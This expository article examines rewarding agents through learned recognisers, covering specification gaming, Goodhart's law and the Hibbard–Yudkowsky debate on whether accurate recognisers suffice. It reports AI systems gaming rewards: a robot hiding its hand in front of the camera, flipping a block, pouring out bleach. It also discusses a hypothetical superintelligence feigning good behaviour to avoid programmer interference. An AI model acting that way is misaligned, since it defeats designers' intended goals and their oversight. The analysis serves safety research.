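# Rewards attached to learned perceptual categories

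## What it means to reward a category

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, training tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . Because nobody has to show the agent the right move, it can become better at a task than its teachers, but it can also learn to do something they never intended.

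The reward function is the rule that supplies the number, and often a person writes it by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking figure whose reward combines a term for survival, a term for forward movement and a penalty for effort. When the task has a definite end state, the function can return 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 otherwise. An agent may take a very long time to reach that state, so designers often reward it for getting closer instead, by setting the reward to minus the remaining distance. These are all outcome rewards, which are based on a directly measured result such as a distance or a game score.

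It is hard to say what a formula should measure to reward a household robot for keeping a room tidy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a robot arm that arranges objects on a desk, and concluded in *Knolling Bot* that "no simple equation can encapsulate the diverse aspects" of a tidy space. In one of their examples, a small yellow motor could sensibly go in any of three places, depending on whether one sorts by type, sorts by colour or saves space. A program that minimises its average error across the three answers puts the motor at their midpoint, which is on top of a utility knife.

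People can't write a formula for a tidy room, but they can recognise one and label pictures of rooms as tidy or untidy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on this ability in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Machine learning is good at learning fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples, and some of the things users want may have no crisp definition. Designers therefore train a recogniser, a learned system that classifies inputs by whether they belong to a category, and give the agent a category reward when the recogniser classifies its input as a member. The recogniser then serves as a reward model, which is any learned model that supplies the reward where no hand-written rule can.

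Another motive for rewarding a learned category is to save labour. A hand-written reward for putting a bowl on a plate needs a distance to the target and a success condition (the bowl is resting on the plate and the gripper is open), and the next task needs a new reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that replace this work with a reusable evaluator. Many use vision-language models, which learn from both images and text and can answer questions about a video.

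Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) developed a tidying robot of roughly this kind, described in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*. They designed 413 tidy table patterns by hand in a simulator, then used a program to scatter the objects one at a time. They scored the five scenes in each sequence from 0 for the messiest to 1 for the tidy table, in steps of 0.25, and trained a neural network to predict the score from a picture. The robot searches for moves whose predicted result scores highly, and a table counts as tidy once its score passes 0.85.

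### A difference of degree

Outcome rewards pass through instruments as well. Even the score of a board game, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out, has to come from a sensor or a set of transistors somewhere, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it. Nor does a direct measurement guarantee that the designers measured the right thing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that should have stacked a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm simply flipped the block over. (A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Specification gaming* adds a detail: the arm earned a fixed bonus once the face was more than 3 cm up, so extra height earned nothing.)

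The two kinds of reward differ in how much processing lies between the world and the reward value. An engineer can list most of the ways a height sensor goes wrong. A recogniser's errors are harder to list, because it learned its category boundary from examples, nobody wrote that boundary down, and there are far too many possible images to check.

Let s be the state of the world, including where every sock and cup in the room actually is, and let o be the observation, here the camera image. The recogniser's output, c(o), is 1 if it classifies the image as "tidy room" and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is r = c(o). The intended goal is U(s), which measures how good the state is by the designers' standards. The robot never receives U(s). A category reward works if an agent trained towards high c(o) also brings about high U(s).

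### Four gaps

There are four places where it can fail to, and they need different repairs.

The naming gap is the difference between the goal and the category the designers chose to name. If the robot sweeps a half-finished jigsaw back into its box and moves the pills from the bedside table to a drawer, anyone would call the room tidy, but its owner is worse off. Kee and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their network, which works from appearance alone and often ignores what objects are for. A single label can also hide differences in importance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a cleaning robot in a house where a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A reward that counts every room equally favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against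 2.5). In that setting, reward hacking is possible exactly when the true values and the stand-in reward rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

Even if "tidy" is what the owner wants, the recogniser may fire on the wrong things. This is the recogniser gap. A false positive occurs when the recogniser fires though the intended thing is absent, and a false negative occurs when it does not fire though the thing is present. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, made both errors. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ends with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully pulled a drawer open. At the 0.85 threshold, about one in thirteen of the tables that Kee and colleagues' network passed as tidy was not fully tidy, and the network missed 28% of the fully tidy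 tables. Their headline result is 85% success over 20 trials with a real robot, but they judged success by the same score that steers the robot. In a fairer test, 17 people rearranged simulated tables until satisfied. They moved objects 57.2 cm on the tables this system had arranged, compared with 65.3 cm and 88.2 cm for two rivals, which is decent evidence that the score tracks something people care about.

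The camera gap is harder to close. If the robot shoves everything under the bed, out of shot, the camera produces the same image o as it would if the room were tidy, so the reward c(o) is the same in both cases, whatever c is. More labels won't help, but a second camera or a memory of earlier frames might. Krakovna and colleagues report that a simulated agent meant to grasp an object instead learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the video. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn that reward by closing its eyes. Current evaluators offer little protection. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on videos of real robots, and none signalled when the decisive view was missing.

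The remaining gap, the learning gap, is between the reward and what the agent's learned estimates steer it towards. Besides a policy, an agent may learn a world-model, which represents how things are and what its actions would lead to, and a value function, which estimates how good a situation or plan is. The reward shapes the value function during training, but the two can differ. Suppose every tidy room in the training flat also had a full laundry basket. The robot may come to value full baskets. In a new house it would then empty the wardrobe into the basket, and keep doing so even though c(o) stays at 0. This can happen when the recogniser makes no mistake and the camera misses nothing. Leike and colleagues describe a related notion, the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward function one would infer from the agent's behaviour. They list sparse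 rewards, too little exploration and distribution shift (a change between the situations seen in training and those met later) among its causes. People show a similar gap: they evolved a liking for sugar when it was scarce and went along with nutrition, and they still like it now that the connection no longer holds.

Reward hacking usually means gaining high reward in a way that fails the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. It starts from the difference between the true objective and its stand-in, which here would be U(s) − c(o), and counts as hacking only cases where training raises the stand-in while the true objective gets worse. That seems too narrow for robots. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a learned visual reward model to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.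 Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, and failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. The robot improved in task success but also picked up a bad habit that the reward model rewarded.

### Goodhart's law

A recogniser can look accurate on a test set and still fail as a reward, because testing doesn't put its output under the optimisation pressure that training does. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The gaps above are places where the reward and the goal can differ, and Goodhart's law describes what optimisation then does to those gaps. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, using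 a goal G(s), a metric M(s), and a regulator who keeps only the states where M(s) clears some threshold. For the tidy room, G is U and M is the recogniser's output, pictured here as a graded score.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. Suppose M = G + noise, and the robot tries a hundred arrangements and keeps the top scorer. That arrangement is probably tidier than most, but its score probably also benefited from good lighting. If real tidiness and noise follow bell curves of equal width, an arrangement that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in real tidiness. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact metric has this problem. It is also the mildest of the four kinds, because, as Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, the top scorer is still the best bet as long as nobody takes its score at face value.

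In *extremal* Goodhart, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Among photographs of lived-in rooms, those with fewer things on the floor are tidier. If the robot carries the furniture out into the garden, the bare room scores higher than any photograph the recogniser learned from. The post's example is basketball, where height helps, yet the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. One proposed remedy is to optimise less hard. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of a range of actions that the designers already trust. If the score's average error over that range is at most e, the chosen action's score will be too high by at most 100e on average. They concede that finding a trusted range is a separate problem.

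*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an agent changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't bring it about. If people who keep tidy rooms also tend to put out fresh flowers, the recogniser may learn to count flowers as evidence of tidiness. Someone who picks photographs with flowers from a stack will still find tidy rooms, but a robot that sets a vase of flowers down in a mess gets the score without tidying. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot whose designers notice that it uses more bleach when it cleans more, so they reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

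The *adversarial* form involves someone with different aims. A teenager who knows where the camera points can heap clothes in the blind spot and collect the pocket money. The robot itself may also be the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the regulator gives an agent an incentive tied to the metric, and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator hadn't considered. They call this the cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training with a category reward closely resembles offering such a bounty.

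These forms are not sharply separated. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional form hardly resembles what Goodhart was talking about. The order in which the forms appear may matter more to a designer. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly, regressional effects appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, a recogniser that held up under a weak agent may still fail under a stronger one.

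### Five views

Researchers disagree about whether designers can specify a category reward so that the agent pursues what the designers intended, and there are five main answers.

- An accurate recogniser is enough, as Bill Hibbard proposed for machines that would learn to recognise human happiness.
- No set of examples can fix the category, because many different categories agree on every example and part ways on cases the agent could bring about.
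- Reward should depend on the state of the world as the agent understands it, and not on how that state appears to a sensor.
- Value should attach to a concept the agent has already learned, which spares the designers from defining it again.
- Simple built-in detectors, though crude, can label learned concepts well enough for learning to do the rest.

People who hold these views disagree about whether training against a recogniser exposes its errors or exploits them, and about how robots behave when their reward depends on a camera image. They also disagree about which feature a learner will pick up when several coincide in training, and about what changes when the rewarded category is a person.

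## The view that an accurate recogniser is enough

If a robot earns reward for a room that isn't tidy, the obvious fix is a more accurate recogniser. People who hold this view think that fix is enough, because once the recogniser judges at least as well as people do, an agent trained to raise its output will do what people meant. An early statement of the view, by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, concerns human happiness and machines far more intelligent than people.

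Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected governing such machines by laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are always ambiguous. He pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Anything that learns needs values to reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, so he proposed to build in the right values. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. Those machines would also learn to predict human happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and the predictions would count as values too. In the terms used for the tidy room, c(o) is a happiness recogniser, and its designers freeze it before the powerful agent starts to learn.

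Hibbard did see a naming gap here. A machine that maximises average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If one person scores 8 on a scale from −10 to 10 and another scores −6, the average is 1, but it rises to 8 if the second person dies. Hibbard's 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* suggested that the machine keep counting the dead at the lowest score, which in this example would bring the average down to −1.

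### Drugs, dolls and smiley faces

In May 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list that a euphoric drug or a vast number of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003) replied that this describes a stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent mind. He argued that intelligence depends on a world-model that predicts the long-term effects of actions. Such a model would link happiness to family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness to loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, who loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and whose developing mind connects those simple values to a much richer picture of her. Hibbard himself cared about hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but this never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

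This argument relies on long-term prediction. Suppose a drug makes someone 10 units happier each day for 30 days, then 1 unit less happy each day for ten years. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day values the drug at about +186 and would supply it. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the value is about −2,749. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, therefore asked for discount rates that give heavy weight to long-term life satisfaction.

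But no discount rate helps if the pleasure never wears off. In June 2006 another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, suggested that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise someone in that condition as satisfied with life. They see satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work, and they also listen to what people say. A machine that recognised satisfaction as people do would get no reward for switching the pleasure centres on. This reply depends entirely on the recogniser and no longer involves forecasting.

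Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether a machine with Hibbard's values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In a message of 5 June 2006, Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than people and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

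The objection is partly right, because an agent whose world-model separates people from pictures has the information that the reward needs. But the world-model and the recogniser can be different networks, as they are in the 2001 design. There, simple machines learn first, and engineers freeze what they learned. The later, more capable agent could distinguish pictures from people while the old recogniser still responded to both.

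Hibbard's 2004 revision partly removes this mismatch. One set of learning processes would recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first set currently defines it. The first set would keep learning for as long as the machine did, and could adapt if people changed, for instance by altering their bodies. On 7 June 2006 Hibbard explicitly repudiated the hard-wired version.

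Yudkowsky (2006) saw no relevant difference between the two proposals, and maintained that a machine can tell two things apart without sorting them into the categories people want. In his message of 15 June, Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was the better wording, and gave what is probably his best reply. He argued that people agree on most classifications, or they couldn't understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to match that consensus if it is rewarded for doing so. No machine can match everyone on ambiguous cases, but hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a person.

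The revised design could reinforce an early mistake about who counts as a person, because the recogniser is trained on the agreement of those it already recognises as people. Hibbard didn't specify an algorithm, and said he did not pretend to have all the answers.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

For categories simpler than happiness, engineers now routinely train a recogniser and then use it as a reward. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid robot for matching a single-sentence description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

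The recogniser was CLIP, which consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training on captioned pictures makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To compute the reward, the text network encodes the sentence describing the task once. Each time the robot moves, the simulator draws the result and the image network encodes the drawing. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is larger the better they match. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to increase this reward, without any demonstrations of kneeling.

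A picture's vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the background. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the picture, each scaled to length 1. Let proj **s** be the point closest to **s** on the line through **b** and **g**. The reward becomes

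R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj **s** + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

where α is a number from 0 to 1. With α = 0 this is just the cosine again. To see what larger values do, split the distance between picture and goal into a part along the line, d₁, and a part at right angles to it, d₂. The reward then equals 1 − ½(d₁² + (1 − α)²d₂²). Differences along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling" count in full, while with α = ½ the squared distance in every other direction counts for a quarter. Setting α to 1 would ignore those other directions completely, which is risky because a single line may not capture everything that matters about kneeling. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

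Using the plain cosine, the robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting one as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

Their comparison of four sizes of CLIP is better evidence for Hibbard's view. With the three smaller models the robot never learned to kneel, and with the largest it always did. Agreement between the reward and human labels had improved smoothly with size, so the sudden jump in performance would have been hard to predict. Rocamonde and colleagues blamed most of the failures on CLIP's limits, since a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is simply standing. (The robot's round feet may have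 made balancing on one leg impossible under any reward.)

CLIP's performance also depended on how the simulator looked. In the original colours, the robot knelt in only 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. A recogniser can evidently be accurate on the kind of picture it learned from and poor on a simulator's image of the same thing. Rocamonde and colleagues advised independent monitoring of any agent trained this way, and left open how well such rewards withstand optimisation.

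By 2026 researchers were using the method as a baseline for newer ones. *MVR* (2026) compares it with a reward based on videos from several viewpoints and with RoboCLIP, which scores how well the video of a whole attempt matches a description and gives a single reward at the end.

### Asking whether the task is done

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes another kind of recogniser, a success detector built from a vision-language model that answers a true-or-false question. Its input is the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames of the attempt and the last frame from any additional camera. Without writing an explanation, the model scores the words "true" and "false", and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the robot succeeded. With Chen's settings, a difference of 2 in favour of "true" gives a probability of about 0.90. A designer could use that probability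 as the reward, or give a reward of 1 whenever the probability passes a threshold.

Chen tested the detector on recordings and did not train a robot with it. The extra training Chen gave the original model improved recognition in familiar settings but not in unfamiliar ones. On 268 new recordings of a robot model that also appeared in the training data, the detector reached 95.2% accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). On 459 recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, it reached 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%.

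Success detectors are one branch of a larger field. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues sort robotic reward models into five families by the question each model's output is used to answer.

| Family | Question | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | SAFE | A running failure score, with an alarm when it crosses a threshold |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ProcVLM | A list of the remaining actions, then a number from 0 to 1 |
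| Relative | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine | A number from −1 to 1 for the change between two states |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | RynnValue | Seconds left until completion |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Robometer | Progress, success, and a preference between two attempts |

"Accurate" means something different in each row. A slow, careful robot has more seconds left than a fast one at the same stage, so a correct forecast of the time remaining is a poor measure of the quality of the work. A model can also rank two attempts correctly when both failed. The accuracy a designer needs also depends on the use. Choosing the best of several finished attempts requires only ranking them correctly, which the strongest evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested could do. Training a robot on the score requires more, because the robot can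 learn to raise the score without doing the task better (Goodhart's law).

### Teaching a recogniser about failure

Most recorded robot attempts are successful demonstrations, so a recogniser has few failures to learn from. *RoboReward* describes how to turn successes into failures. The researchers kept a video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove can serve as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, or as a complete failure to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, so that many ended with the task unfinished. An automated check removed examples whose label didn't fit a five-point scale, from 1 for no progress to 5 for perfect completion. With the original demonstrations and a set of real attempts scored by people, this made 45,072 training examples. The researchers used these to train two vision-language models,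 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Adding the manufactured failures cut the smaller model's average error on the test set from 1.45 points to 0.845. The test set has 2,831 examples, each checked by a person. The larger RoboReward model came first among 22 models, with an average error of 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and GPT-5 had 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the model that misjudged the toy monkey and the drawer, came eleventh at 0.906. The outside models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

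Accuracy on recordings matters to Hibbard's view only if it leads to better behaviour. In simulation, the researchers trained robots with more and less accurate versions of a reward model and found a correlation of 0.83 between the model's accuracy and the robots' success. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from either a person or one of two models, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

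| Source of the reward | Monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Rewards from the more accurate recogniser produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards did on the first task, and 88% on the second. This is about the most direct support the view has, but the experiment was small. It compared only two recognisers, and a single trial changes a result by 5 percentage points. Training was also short, at 6,000 steps with up to 70 steps per attempt, so the robot had little time to find the recogniser's rarer errors and learn to exploit them.

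The form of the reward also mattered. In simulation, robots trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse.

### How reliable recognition is now

A reward model judges a very large number of situations, so an occasional mistake matters more than it would in a single answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models get easy questions right every time. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

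The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries, four at each of the four variants. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try. The researchers kept only questions that some model got wrong and most people got right, so error rates on everyday pictures are presumably lower.

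About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and directions, and miscounted objects. A robot's success detector has to make similar judgements, such as whether the monkey is on the towel or above it. More reasoning helps little with visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-out-of-16 score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers seven kinds of visual task that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

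Whether a recogniser's errors repeat also matters when it is used for a reward. A designer can reduce random errors by querying the recogniser several times and averaging the results, but if it makes the same error on the same picture every time, an agent can keep returning to that picture to collect the reward. Counting GPT-6.2 Astra as right when any of four tries succeeds raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its remaining errors repeat. A vote among different models may not catch them either, because models tend to fail on the same variants. On one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

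The models' rapid improvement is a fair argument for Hibbard's side. On the visual questions, the 16-out-of-16 score rose from 30.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the view predicts

If an accurate recogniser is enough, failures should become less common as recognisers improve, and the remaining failures should come from things recognisers still have trouble detecting, as CLIP does with crossed arms. The results with larger versions of CLIP and with RoboReward fit this prediction.

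The view also implies that longer training against an accurate recogniser should keep improving the real result, rather than improve it at first and then make it worse. There is less evidence on this. Rocamonde and colleagues judged the version of the robot that had earned the highest reward, and for five poses it was holding the pose. That is mildly encouraging, but a simulated robot that can only move its own body has few ways to produce a misleading image. A harder test would give the agent more ways to change what the recogniser receives, and more time to find them.

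## The view that examples cannot fix the category

Hibbard's proposal depends on a recogniser that stays accurate on anything a powerful machine might build, including things nobody has photographed or labelled. Labelled examples can't guarantee this, as Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* (2008), because an enormous number of categories fit the same examples but differ on new cases, so a learner may extend the category wrongly. He also argued that even a perfect recogniser of smiles would lead to disaster, because a powerful machine could force people to smile. Readers often confuse these two objections, but a better recogniser would help only with the first.

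### Counting the categories

A black-and-white picture that measures 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. A category here is any way of sorting all those pictures into "yes" and "no". Each picture can be sorted into either group, so the number of categories is 2 raised to the number of pictures, or 2^(2^65,536).

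In a much smaller case, with pictures of 2 by 2 pixels, there are 16 possible pictures and 2^16 = 65,536 categories. Each label rules out half of the remaining categories, so ten labels leave 2^6 = 64, all of which fit the labels perfectly. Each of the six unlabelled pictures is in 32 of these categories and outside the other 32. A learner that treats all categories alike can therefore do no better than chance on the next picture, even though it has seen most of the possible pictures. With the larger pictures, such a learner would need labels for all 2^65,536 of them to identify the category.

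Any learner that does better than chance must favour some categories over others before it sees the data, a preference machine learning researchers call inductive bias. Yudkowsky claimed that this bias determines how the learner classifies most new cases and may not match what the user has in mind. He didn't claim that learning is impossible.

### Smiley faces and tanks

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with two small sets of pictures. In the first, the designer labels three smiles as positive and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine then grows into a superintelligence and encounters a second set, which contains one ordinary smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (factories that build things molecule by molecule) and two tiny molecular smiley faces. The designer wants it to accept only the ordinary smile, but a machine that also accepts the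 molecular faces can still classify the first set without error. The second set has 11 pictures, so there are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to sort it, all consistent with the labels on the first.

In *Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that telling things apart is not the same as classifying them. A program can tell two pictures apart by checking whether any pixels differ, but neither picture contains the information needed to decide whether both count as smiles.

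He often made the point with a story about the US Army that he had come across in several versions but never traced to a source. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all of another 100 photographs that they had kept back as a test. But when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

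Yudkowsky called this a parable that "might or might not be fact", so it is weak evidence, and controlled experiments on features that coincide in training are a better guide. In the story, the test missed the problem because the test photographs came from the same batch as the training photographs, and success on one batch does not guarantee success on pictures taken in other circumstances. His 2006 message also told the story in reverse. Someone who wanted a weather detector could give the same photographs to a slightly different algorithm and get a tank detector, and the ambiguity would remain however large the network was.

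Once the designers notice that the tanks were photographed on cloudy days, they can photograph some in sunshine, but they can't correct for coincidences that nobody has noticed. One reader of *Magical Categories* suggested that the learner prefer the simplest category that fits. Another doubted that this would help, because it isn't clear whether "tank" or "cloudy" is simpler, and an anti-tank unit and a solar power company would want different answers from the same photographs.

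Another reader pointed to Scott Aaronson's work on learning quantum states. The number of possibilities there is also doubly exponential, but a learner that only has to answer a given set of questions to a given accuracy needs far fewer examples than one might expect. This is a good reply to an argument based on the number of possibilities alone. It is less reassuring about a machine that can build new things, because it then changes which questions come up.

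The recogniser could also have a third answer, "unfamiliar", and pass such cases to a person. The reader who suggested this saw how it could fail. Suppose the recogniser learned from black dots and registers only their position. It cannot detect anything new about an orange dot in a familiar position, so if people care about colour, it will misclassify the dot instead of passing it to a person.

### Unnatural categories

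More photographs can help a classifier distinguish tanks from weather, but some categories have boundaries that depend on what people value. Yudkowsky called these unnatural categories. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone deciding what a superintelligence should produce wouldn't count paint, or molecules arranged in the shape of a smile, as a smile. The answer depends on the purpose of the classification, which a photograph doesn't show.

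New technology also creates cases that the people who labelled the examples never had to think about. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Suppose a recogniser were trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's view of what to do when a body keeps breathing after most of the mind has gone. No learner can recover that view from the pictures, however good its bias, because the view didn't affect the labels.

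He thought people overlook this for two reasons. They underestimate how complicated their own concepts are, because they don't notice the values and moral reasoning they use to settle borderline cases. They also find the wrong classification so silly that they can't believe an intelligent machine would make it.

The Schiavo case is a stronger argument than the smiley faces, but it supports a different conclusion. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, so a learner with enough evidence about human judgement might well classify it correctly. People disagreed bitterly about Schiavo, so a recogniser that matched human opinion perfectly would have given no clear answer, and its designers couldn't have said which answer was correct. Better learning can't close that part of the recogniser gap, because people have yet to decide where the category's boundary lies.

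### Forced smiles

Suppose Hibbard did convey exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. Yudkowsky predicted that the machine would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had advanced technology of its own, it would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. The recogniser would classify every one correctly, since they would be human smiles. The failure would come from the naming gap, because the designers rewarded smiles when they wanted something else.

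One reader thought this understated the danger. If the machine values every smile equally, the few it gets from its programmers are worth almost nothing compared with the many it could produce later. Its main reason to behave well would be to keep the programmers from interfering, and it might even claim to have understood the morality behind their training.

Yudkowsky extended the objection to Hibbard's 2004 design, in which human agreement trains the recogniser of happiness. He said that machine might mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. This example combines the two objections. If the things only resemble programmers, the machine has wrongly extended the category "people who agree" to include them. If they are real people whom the machine has manipulated into agreeing, the recogniser is accurate, but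 agreement was the wrong thing to reward.

Hibbard's later target, satisfaction with life, handles wired faces fairly well, because hardly anyone would call the people who have them satisfied. But satisfaction may also leave out things that people want. Another reader imagined a machine that maximised genuine happiness and turned the galaxy into a pleasant garden, where everything people value besides happiness was lost.

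### Legg on deep abstractions

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, challenged the argument in the comments. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, but argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligence might therefore fill the world with smiley faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people. He thought the tank network failed because it learned from scratch, on a few examples that all contained the same bias. He expected a machine that had processed vast amounts of information from many sources to form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. Engineers could then open up its "brain" and make those models its goals, which he suspected would not be very hard.

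Yudkowsky replied that there is no single deep abstraction for any given thing. An apple is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He also distinguished categories that help us predict the world from those that help us decide what to do. Poisons, for instance, have little in common as substances, but we group them by what they do to the human body. "Right" similarly depends on the complicated workings of human morality.

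Legg pointed out that he had never seen hemlock but knew it was poisonous because every account of Socrates' trial mentions it. A machine could learn about morality in the same way. Soap operas, political debates and a phone call from a friend after a break-up are full of moral judgements, and a machine that ignored these judgements would be unable to explain much of what people do.

Yudkowsky responded with a narrower claim. He accepted that a machine would learn what people approve of. But people also respond favourably to bribes, cocaine and arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. A machine that only has to predict or manipulate people does not need to distinguish this kind of approval from what they would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. As an analogy, he described a man who believes there is a diamond in a locked safe. To predict what the man will do, a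 machine needs to know what he believes, but not what is in the safe.

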